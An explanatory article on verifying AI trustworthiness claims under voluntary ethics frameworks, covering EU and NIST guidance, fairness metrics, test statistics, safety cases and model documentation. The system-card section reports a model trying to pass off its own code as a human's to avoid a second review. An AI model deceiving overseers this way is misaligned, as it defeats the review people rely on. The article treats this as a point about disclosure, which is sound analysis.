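# Verifying the trustworthiness of AI systems in industry under voluntary ethics frameworks

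## Voluntary AI ethics frameworks and what it means to verify them

A voluntary AI ethics framework is a set of principles, guidelines or pledges on artificial intelligence that a company adopts without being legally required to. Verifying what the company then says about its AI means gathering evidence that lets someone else judge whether it is true. Most guidance on trustworthy AI is voluntary, so companies have a large say in how anyone checks them.

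A hospital considering a tool for ranking job applicants might read on the vendor's website that the tool is fair and that the company follows recognised principles of responsible AI. If the hospital asks how the company knows this, the company might reply that its engineers strip names and photographs from applications, that it has compared the scores of men and women, that an outside firm looked at the tool last year, or that it has an ethics board. These replies concern different things, and the hospital cannot tell from any one of them whether the tool will rank next month's applicants fairly.

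### What the frameworks contain

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an independent expert group wrote after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft, define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They then set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight: the system helps people make informed decisions, and people can oversee it;
- technical robustness and safety: it is accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong;
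- privacy and data governance: the company protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it;
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and can get an explanation suited to them;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and the company involves those with a stake in it;
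- societal and environmental well-being: the company weighs effects on society, other living beings and future generations;
- accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can assess the algorithms, data and design, and people have a route to redress.

The expert group also drafted a checklist of questions that companies can use to assess themselves against each requirement. Organisations tried it out in the second half of 2019, and the group published the final version in July 2020. *Recital 27*, in the preamble to the EU's binding AI Act, describes the seven requirements as "non-binding" and encourages companies and standards bodies to draw on them for voluntary practices.

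The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, organises its AI Risk Management Framework around four functions, or types of activity, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into categories and subcategories. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the whole organisation. "Map" establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, and should give the company enough information to decide whether to go ahead. "Measure" tests and tracks the risks found through mapping, and "manage" responds to them, which may mean recalibrating a system or withdrawing it. The framework also names the qualities these activities are meant to achieve (validity and reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy, and fairness with harmful bias managed).

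For the vendor of the ranking tool, the most relevant subcategory is probably Measure 2.11, under which a company evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. NIST does not say which measure of fairness to use or what result would be acceptable. Under Measure 2.6, on safety, the remaining risk should stay within the organisation's risk tolerance, which the organisation sets itself under other subcategories. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors, so a company can satisfy it without using outside assessors. Users may also choose some categories and leave out others. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses the framework even if it has done very little about bias. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0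 ("SI" for super intelligence), which keeps the same four functions.

Company pledges are usually shorter than either document. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) notes that many organisations' ethical charters include keeping AI under human direction and avoiding the creation or reinforcement of unfair bias. Companies also make joint commitments, as in the White House accord of September 2026. By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had issued statements of principle, according to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). These statements resemble each other, though perhaps less than they seem to. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) compares five prominent sets and calls the consensus among them fragile, because each set has gaps and the wording varies enough that the same term may not mean the same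 thing.

### Claim, criterion, evidence, assessor, report

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, describes an audit as a structured process for assessing an organisation's past or present behaviour against predefined standards. Auditing is one of several forms of verification, all of which need the same five parts.

The claim is the statement being verified, here that the ranking tool is fair. The criterion is the rule for judging whether the claim is true, and the choice of criterion can determine the verdict before anyone looks at data. If the tool advances 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, it fails a criterion that requires equal pass rates. It may still meet one that requires qualified men and qualified women to advance equally often, if a smaller share of the women are qualified.

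Evidence is whatever the check relies on, such as test results, records, source code or interviews. Mökander recounts a well-tried way that social scientists produce evidence about hiring. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. A tester can check hiring software the same way, by submitting matched pairs of applications and comparing the scores. This would show whether the name affects the ranking, but not whether the tool marks down some other feature, such as a gap in employment, that is more common in one group than another.

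The assessor is the person or body that compares the evidence with the criterion. The report describes for others what the assessor did and found. If it omits the criterion or the version of the tool examined, the hospital cannot tell exactly what the assessor was satisfied with.

In a first-party check, the vendor examines its own tool. In a second-party check, a customer or partner examines it, as when the hospital runs the tool on its own past applications before signing. In a third-party check, an outside body with no stake in the result examines it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives two reasons why outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible: organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results externally. Internal audits can still be sound. A vendor's own staff can see the training data and the discarded versions, which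 a customer normally cannot, and they can act before release. An outside audit after release may find a harm that has already spread.

Auditors can also be more or less independent. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, accept a government body, a contractor or a designated unit inside a large company as the auditor, so long as it works independently of the day-to-day management of the company being audited. Financial firms combine several levels of independence in the "three lines of defence", which give separate roles to management, internal auditors and external auditors. An outside firm that depends on the vendor for its next contract is formally a third party but still has a stake in the result.

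Checks also differ in what they examine. A product check examines the tool itself, usually through its outputs. A process check examines how the company builds, tests and updates its tools, and an organisational check examines who is responsible, who can stop a release and what managers reward. Mökander mainly distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which study a system's properties, from process-oriented audits, which study the provider's governance and quality management, and finds that researchers working on one seldom talk to those working on the other. The hospital has reason to want both, because a vendor with careful procedures can still ship a biased tool, and a tool that passes its test in March may have changed by June. Safety engineering gives another reason to look beyond the product, since most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling,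 and comparatively few from component failures.

### What changes when the framework does not bind

Company accounts, unlike voluntary AI ethics frameworks, came under a legal requirement. Mökander recounts that Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 obliged directors to issue audited financial statements to investors, so directors could no longer choose whether to have the accounts audited or share them.

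Under a voluntary framework, the vendor of the ranking tool can pick the criterion, and may well choose a definition of fairness that its tool already meets. It also sets the scope, which might cover the English-language version and leave out the Spanish one. It appoints and pays the assessor, then chooses whether to publish the whole report, a summary, a badge on its website or nothing. Binding law, such as the EU AI Act's regime for high-risk systems, takes some of these choices away from the company.

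An example with invented numbers illustrates how much it matters that vendors can choose which results to publish. Suppose that half of all ranking tools are fair, and that a certain test passes 90% of the fair ones and 30% of the unfair ones. If every vendor runs the test once and publishes the result, a tool with a published pass is fair with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Now suppose every vendor runs three such tests, with independent errors, and announces a pass if its tool passes any of them. Almost all the fair tools (99.9%) get at least one pass, but so do about 66% of the unfair ones. The probability that a tool with an announced pass is fair drops to 60%, not much better than the 50% the hospital started from, even though no vendor has said anything false. Real tests overlap, which would make the drop smaller, but the example still gives the hospital a reason to ask what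 other tests the vendor ran, or to agree on the test before anyone runs it.

Neither the EU guidelines nor the NIST framework sets a penalty for failing an assessment. The vendor may fix the tool, narrow the claim, look for a more lenient assessor or do nothing. Customers can leave, but only if they find out about the failure.

Voluntary checks can still be useful. A vendor can use the same freedom to go further than any law would require, by letting the hospital choose the criterion or by promising in advance to publish whatever the assessor finds. A reader of the report has to know how the vendor used that freedom.

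### Being trusted and being trustworthy

A system is trustworthy if it has the qualities that would justify relying on it, and trusted if people do rely on it. A system can have either property without the other. For example, job applicants may distrust a tool that ranks them more evenly than a tired recruiter would, and a hospital may trust a tool because the vendor's website carries a seal.

Frameworks and audits aim at both, which causes some confusion. NIST presented its framework at launch as part of an effort to cultivate trust in AI technologies, because wide acceptance depends on that trust. Mökander, drawing on Michael Power's study of financial auditing, writes that an audit's primary function is to "produce comfort", even though auditors also look for fraud. Comfort is good when the evidence supports it, but in workplace safety, where audits have a long history, critics have found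 that an audit can shrink to box-ticking and give people a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely. Companies can also mislead people deliberately by using ethical statements or weak checks to look responsible without changing their conduct, which is called ethics washing.

*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) divides trustworthiness into properties such as robustness, explainability, fairness and privacy, and points out that work on one can damage another. Protecting applicants' data may limit how fully the vendor can explain a ranking, and a change that makes the tool fairer overall may make it less accurate for some groups. Improving each property separately therefore does not guarantee a better system, and no single check can establish that a tool is trustworthy. At best, a check supports a claim about one property under stated conditions, and somebody still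 has to judge whether the combination of properties is acceptable.

### Can principles do any work on their own?

Mittelstadt's paper remains a standard statement of the sceptical case. It observes that AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have influenced how doctors behave. Mittelstadt argues that the medical principles had this influence because of the conditions surrounding them, and that AI development lacks four of those conditions.

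Doctors share a common aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to act in their patients' interest, whereas AI developers in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders. This gap can be wide. An applicant whom the ranking tool turns down, for example, is not even the vendor's customer. Medicine's long professional history, including scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, has also produced detailed norms of good conduct. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such tradition. Medicine also has proven methods for turning principles into daily practice, including ethics committees, licensing and professional boards. Doctors are easier to hold accountable too, because they can lose their licence for negligence, and most countries do not require software engineers to have one.

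Mittelstadt thinks that without these supports, agreement on principles is largely agreement on words. "Fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested concepts, meaning people can sincerely and reasonably disagree about what they require. People who disagree about fairness can all sign a charter that promises it, which postpones the disagreement until a developer has to write the code. A company gives up nothing by signing, and its reputation benefits at once.

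Mittelstadt also cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes of conduct found that a code had a discernible effect only where organisations enforced it and built it into their culture. This research concerns professional and corporate codes in general, but it is fairly safe to infer that the findings also apply to AI principles.

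Some of this is out of date, since the EU now has a binding AI law and researchers have proposed many auditing methods since 2019. The point about aims has held up better, because no audit method changes whom a company works for. The comparison with medicine may be slightly too generous to medicine, since hospitals have budgets and private firms develop many drugs. Mittelstadt answers that strict regulation limits those pressures, so the argument depends mostly on accountability and less on shared values.

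The main reply grants that principles guarantee nothing but holds that they can still guide audits. Raji and colleagues accept that AI principles are vague and offer little accountability, but propose using them as a "North Star" for internal audits in the absence of more formal standards. Before release, the auditors take the company's declared principles, ask how the system might fail to meet them, and build the risk analysis around those failures. Mökander and Floridi make a similar case for ethics-based auditing, a structured assessment of whether conduct fits stated principles. In their account, the auditor identifies the values a system already embodies, rather than prescribing the correct theory of fairness, and makes sure that someone has asked the right questions, so that the company can publicly defend how it resolves conflicts between values.

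This seems right but incomplete. Outsiders can hold a company to a promise to avoid unfair bias, and an audit forces the company to say what it meant by the term. If the company publishes that meaning, the audit partly answers Mittelstadt's complaint about hidden disagreement. It does much less about sanctions. Mökander and Floridi list 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing, including that nobody has settled who audits whom, that auditors may lack the access they need, and that companies may not act on the flaws auditors find. Mittelstadt also recommends independent ethical auditing, alongside binding accountability structures and licences for developers of high-risk systems, so the dispute is mostly over how much an audit can achieve without binding structures and licences. Either way, an auditor checking a promise to "avoid unfair bias" must first decide what would count as a breach.

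## Turning an ethical principle into a claim that can be checked

"Our tool is fair" is hard to check because almost any result is compatible with it. To make it checkable, the vendor of the ranking tool must turn the principle into a requirement for this tool, choose something to measure, set a threshold for success, and collect evidence. The table shows these steps for the ranking tool and for a second invented product, a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines.

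| Step | Ranking tool | Medicines chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Fairness | Safety |
| Requirement | The tool does not put applicants at a disadvantage because of sex or ethnicity | The chatbot does not recommend dangerous doses |
| Measure | Each group's selection rate, divided by the highest group's rate | Share of answers that contain a dangerous dose |
| Threshold | At least 0.8 for every group | At most 1 in 1,000 |
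| Evidence | Records of all applicants over a year | 3,000 test questions, with a pharmacist grading the answers |

Every step involves a judgement, even those that look technical. Schmitz, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *The why and how of trustworthy AI*, counted more than 20 proposed fairness metrics and found no official statement on which to use for a given purpose or what values to accept. They suggest that a company start from the damage a failure could do. The company would then drop the dimensions that do not matter for the application, such as fairness in a production plant, and analyse the others in detail. It would state which remaining risks it would accept and translate these targets into criteria, preferably numerical ones. After that, it would document its safeguards and argue that they meet the criteria. This order has the advantage that the company commits to a threshold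 before it knows how its system scores.

The idea of treating ethical promises as claims to verify owes much to Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. They define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear. Their sample claims range from a promise to follow stated protocols for using data, which someone with access to the logs could check, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which would need a lot of breaking down first. They sort the ways of supporting claims into three groups:

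- Institutional mechanisms affect people's incentives and what outsiders can see. They include third-party audits, red-team exercises (in which testers attack a system as an adversary would), bounties for finding bias or safety flaws, and sharing reports of incidents.
- Software mechanisms provide evidence about particular systems. They include audit trails, methods for interpreting how a model works, and machine learning techniques that protect privacy.
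- Hardware mechanisms concern the computers themselves. They include secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing power for academics who could not otherwise test companies' claims.

A single claim may need more than one of these. For example, an outside auditor of the ranking tool could compare selection rates, but would need an audit trail to know which version of the tool had ranked which applicants. Brundage and colleagues also accept that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

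### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose the tool selects 300 of 600 applicants in group A for interview, and 120 of 400 in group B. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and their ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. This is below the 0.8 threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, which auditors of real hiring tools also often use. The tool would have had to select 160 applicants from group B to reach 0.8.

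The rule comes from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below four-fifths will "generally" count as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The gap in the example is about six standard errors wide, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the tool had selected five of ten applicants in one group and three of ten in the other, the ratio would also have been 0.6, but selecting one more applicant from the second group would have raised it to 0.8.

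The claim must also specify whether it covers the tool or the whole hiring process. Under the guidelines, the agencies usually don't examine the individual components if the process as a whole has no adverse impact, so a tool with a ratio of 0.6 could escape scrutiny because later interviews offset it. A process can also discriminate even when each part appears compliant. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes such a case, which combines a résumé parser that ignores group membership, a ranking algorithm tuned for equal selection rates and an employer's cutoff that meets the four-fifths rule. The paper recommends that vendors disclose which definition of fairness each part uses, and that auditors and employers check the combined system.

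The rule now has weaker official standing. In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The Justice Department had concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC wrote in a summary of its plan, quoted by National Law Review, that rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines. Employers can still be liable for neutral policies that disproportionately burden a protected group, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). The vendor can keep 0.8 as its threshold, but it now has more reason to explain that choice.

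### Fairness measures that conflict

The vendor might object that selection rates are the wrong measure, because more of the applicants in group A are qualified. Suppose that this is true, and that 300 people in group A and 120 in group B could do the job well. The tool's results could then look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 (50%) | 120 (30%) |
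| Selected | 300 | 120 |
| Selected and qualified | 240 | 96 |
| Selected but unqualified | 60 | 24 |

In both groups, 80% of the people selected are qualified, and the tool misses 20% of the qualified applicants. The tool therefore treats the groups the same by these two measures. But it selects 60 of the 300 unqualified applicants in group A, or 20%, and 24 of the 280 in group B, or about 8.6%, so an unqualified applicant in group A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one in group B.

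This difference follows from an equation that holds within each group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. With PPV at 0.8 and FNR at 0.2, a base rate of 0.5 gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and a base rate of 0.3 gives 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.086. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their FPRs must differ unless the tool selects no unqualified applicants.

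Equalising selection rates at 50% would limit the positive predictive value (PPV) in group B. The tool would have to select 200 people from that group, of whom at most 120 could be qualified, so PPV could not exceed 60%.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were correct. Because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, a label that was equally reliable for both groups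 had to produce unequal error rates.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express probabilities. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, three conditions cannot all hold: a given score means the same probability in each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group, and so do people who turn out negative. This applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the tool with human recruiters would not remove the conflict.

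Fairness criteria are easier to satisfy approximately than exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the three conditions can all nearly hold only when the data are close to one of those two special cases, but "close" may be loose enough to be useful. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 empirical study in which allowing small violations often made it possible to meet several criteria at once, especially with more accurate models. In the hiring example, if the tool selected 12 more unqualified applicants from group B, the gap in false positive rates would shrink from about 11 percentage points to 7, but a 7-point gap in PPV would open up. Whether that is an improvement depends on who bears each kind of error, which the equation does not determine.

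*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria, however long, can certify that an algorithm is fair. It attributes this to differences between the groups' data. Without them, any algorithm that ignored group membership would satisfy every criterion. The vendor can still support a claim such as "qualified applicants in both groups had an 80% chance of selection last year", and should probably publish that instead of "our tool is fair".

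### What 3,000 clean tests can support

Suppose the pharmacist checking the medicines chatbot finds no dangerous dose in 3,000 answers. If the chatbot failed independently on each question with probability q, its chance of passing all 3,000 would be (1 − q) to the power 3,000, which equals 5% when q is about 0.1%. With any higher failure rate, the pharmacist would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because with no failures in n tests the bound is roughly 3/n.

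The chatbot just meets the threshold of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it would recommend 10,000 dangerous doses in ten million uses. The true number may be much lower, perhaps zero, but 3,000 clean tests cannot rule out 10,000. The vendor would need about three million clean tests to reduce the upper limit to ten.

Even the 0.1% figure assumes that the tests resemble real use, as they would if the vendor had drawn them at random from the questions patients will ask. Suppose 5% of real questions are about children's doses and the chatbot gets 10% of those dangerously wrong, but the test included none. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 50,000 failures in ten million uses, and the clean test result is no evidence against this. The figure also assumes that the tests are independent. If the vendor wrote 300 questions and rephrased each one ten times, the result may be little more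 informative than 300 tests, for which the bound is 1%. And if an earlier version failed on some of the questions and the vendor fixed those answers, a clean second run on the same questions is little evidence of how the chatbot will answer new ones.

### Whether the measure captures the claim

A measure has construct validity if it captures what the claim is about. The term comes from psychological testing, and the EEOC guidelines apply it to hiring. An employer can defend a selection test by showing that it measures characteristics that matter for success in the job. The employer can instead show that scores predict job performance (criterion-related validity) or that the test's content represents important parts of the job (content validity).

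Suppose the vendor trained the ranking tool on managers' ratings of past employees. The tool may predict those ratings well, and so appear to predict performance, even though the ratings partly reflect whom the managers liked.

The fairness measures have the same weakness, because someone had to decide which applicants in the table counted as qualified. If managers had underrated people from group B, the true base rates might be equal, and the vendor's defence of its unequal selection rates would fail. The COMPAS debate has a similar problem. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, and arrests depend on where police look as well as who commits crimes. More data of the same kind would not fix this in either case.

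Some evidence suggests that the choice of fairness measure matters in hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The result appeared to reach parity on traditional measures, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%. A vendor that relied only on the traditional measures could have claimed success despite this disparity.

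The chatbot's measure counts only dangerous doses, so an answer that tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday would pass, although most people would call it unsafe. The pharmacist may also miss some dangerous doses when grading. If the pharmacist notices only half of them, the upper bound after 3,000 apparently clean tests rises to 0.2%. The vendor could estimate the share missed by planting known errors among the answers, or by having a second pharmacist grade a sample independently.

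### Safety cases

A reader needs to see how the test result, the comparison with real questions and the check on the grading together bear on the claim. Safety engineers show these connections in a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing this method, in particular the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework that the aviation, nuclear and defence industries use. In this framework, an argument is the explanation of why a piece of evidence supports a claim. Large claims break down into subclaims, and any claim made without justification counts as an assumption.

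The top claim for the chatbot might be that it is safe enough to answer adult patients' questions about medicines at this hospital. The vendor could divide it into four subclaims:

- The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in at most 0.1% of answers. The evidence is the 3,000 tests and the check on the grading.
- The test questions resemble real ones. The evidence is a comparison with questions that the hospital's patients have asked.
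- A pharmacist intercepts most dangerous answers before patients see them. The evidence is a trial with planted errors.
- The version in use is the version that the vendor tested. The evidence is the log of updates.

Laying the case out like this shows which parts depend on others. If the second subclaim fails, the 3,000 tests lose most of their value, even though the tests themselves are sound. The case also exposes assumptions that are easy to miss. If the chatbot fails in at most 0.1% of answers and the pharmacist intercepts 90% of planted errors, multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate gives a ceiling of 1,000 dangerous answers in ten million. This assumes that the pharmacist is as good at catching the chatbot's real errors as the planted ones. If the real errors tend to be plausible, the pharmacist will probably miss more of them.

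A safety case can mislead, because its author wants the top claim to be true and is likely to look harder for support than for objections. Brundage and colleagues note that the process usually includes independent challenge and review, and a regulator may withhold a certificate until it is satisfied with the argument. A company following a voluntary framework has to arrange its own independent challenge. The hospital could ask who tried to find fault with the case and what the vendor changed as a result.

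### Principles that resist measurement

Some principles are much harder to put through these steps. Schmitz and colleagues observe that it is unclear how to measure how much autonomy an AI application leaves its users. One could count how often recruiters overrule the ranking tool. But a low rate might mean that they agree with it after careful thought or that they accept its rankings without thinking, and a high rate might only mean that the tool is bad. Dignity is even harder to measure. A survey could ask rejected applicants whether they felt respected, but people who expect poor treatment may not complain about it, and a polite rejection letter could raise the score without changing how the company treats anyone.

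Parts of an ethical principle can be checked. *From Trustworthy Principles to a Trustworthy Development Process* (Hohma and Lütge, 2023) lists obligations under each of the EU guidelines' seven requirements. Those under human agency and oversight include both protecting human autonomy and making it possible to terminate the system. An assessor can test whether the system can be terminated by trying to switch it off. The danger is that the company then reports the working off switch as evidence that it respects autonomy.

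The alternative is deliberation, in which people with different stakes discuss the system and give reasons for a decision. The case for it is strongest where people disagree about what a principle means. Suppose one applicant finds it degrading to be rejected by a machine, while another prefers a machine to a prejudiced recruiter. A dignity score would have to be based on one of these views, and the formula would hide that choice. In a discussion, both applicants can object and the company has to answer them. Schmitz and colleagues recommend consulting stakeholders on the choice of fairness metrics and setting up an ethics review board to decide on trade-offs and take responsibility for them. Discussion among experts from several fields is also central to Z-Inspection, a method for assessing AI systems.

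Under a voluntary framework, a company can choose who takes part in deliberation and ignore what they conclude. A claim to have deliberated is also harder to disprove than a ratio of 0.6. An outsider can still check whether rejected applicants took part, whether the company published their objections along with its replies, and whether the tool changed. A company could do all of this and still treat applicants badly, so these checks only support a claim about how it reached its decision. Deliberation should also not replace measurement where measurement works. If the vendor's board discusses fairness at length without looking at the selection rates of 50% and 30%, the hospital should ask for those rates.

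## Documentation: model cards, system cards and transparency reports

The hospital would probably look for the ranking tool's selection rates in the vendor's documentation. AI companies publish several kinds of document that could contain such figures, and the people who made the product normally write them:

- A datasheet describes a dataset, such as the past applications from which the tool learned. The people who assembled the data fill it in, so that others can judge what the data are suitable for.
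- A model card describes a single model. The developer records how it trained and tested the model, what it intends the model for, and the known limits, including bias.
- A FactSheet, a format from IBM, describes an AI service or component that another company may build into its own product. The supplier fills it in and reports the safety and performance tests it has run.
- A system card describes a whole AI product, including the safeguards around the model. The leading AI labs now publish these when they release new models.

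FactSheets are modeled on the declarations in which a manufacturer states that a part, such as a computer chip, meets a standard. Knowles and Richards (2021) point out in *The Sanction of Authority* that such a declaration helps a company choose good components but does not guarantee the system built from them.

In a transparency report, a company discloses its practices, sometimes by answering questions written by outsiders. The best-known set of questions is the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, discussed below.

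### A system card from June 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is more than 300 pages long. The two products use the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. The table sorts some of the card's statements by how far an outsider could check them.

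| Anthropic's statement | What an outsider can check | What the reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Its web crawler follows websites' opt-out instructions | Website operators can look for the crawler's visits in their logs | What other data the company used, and how much |
| Fable 5 achieves certain benchmark scores | Users can rerun some of the tests | Results that depend on in-house methods |
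| Testing by METR, an outside evaluator, was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research | Readers can ask METR or look for its own account | Whether the summary reflects everything METR found |
| Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons | Very little, because few people have access | The tests and the judgement based on them |
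| The model's internal activity shows awareness that some of its actions are transgressive | Nothing, without access to the model's internals | The whole analysis |
| The company works only with data-work platforms that share its belief in fair pay | Nothing, because the section on these workers names no platforms or pay rates | The whole claim |

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing frameworks, very large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. For a time, nobody could rerun even the simpler tests, because a US export-control directive led Anthropic to shut down both models for all users. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic disclosed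 more than either about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training.

The card also includes findings that an advertisement would leave out. Anthropic reports that the model once tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, and says the company's judgement about novel weapons is "much less clear" than for earlier models. These admissions are more credible than praise because the company gains little by inventing them, but readers cannot tell from them how many other unfavourable findings it left out.

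### What 32,111 model cards contained

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 1 October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a model card. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
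|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search can show that a section exists, but not whether its contents are accurate or useful. About 85% of the sections on environmental impact, for example, appear to be standard text that model-building software inserted. The evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, which could hide the difference between groups that the hospital wants to know about.

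In an experiment, one of the researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' weekly downloads before and after with those of 92 similar models and found a moderate increase. This suggests that developers benefit from publishing a card, but the researchers did not test whether accurate cards do better than flattering ones.

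Newer figures look better, though they come from a much smaller sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered evaluation metrics. About 60% described uses for which the model was unsuitable, compared with 32% of the documentation examined in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). The studies chose and assessed their documents differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real improvement.

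### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

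The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so most of that gain seems to have disappeared within a year.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the Index itself. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For instance, a company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised the model for. The group of companies also changed. Without the four scored for the first time, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so these four account for roughly half of the drop.

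Some companies, however, became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions from training in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, which are large falls even for a stricter test. Companies were also less willing to submit reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to do so, down from 74% in 2024.

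The indicators on testing matter most for verification. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and of those, only IBM made its evaluations reproducible.

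A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, but not that the disclosures are true or that the model is safe. A company can even earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model. If that is right, a hospital that asks for selection rates is more likely to get them than a job applicant who asks.

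### Selective results, unnamed testers and outdated cards

A document with every section filled in can still mislead. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

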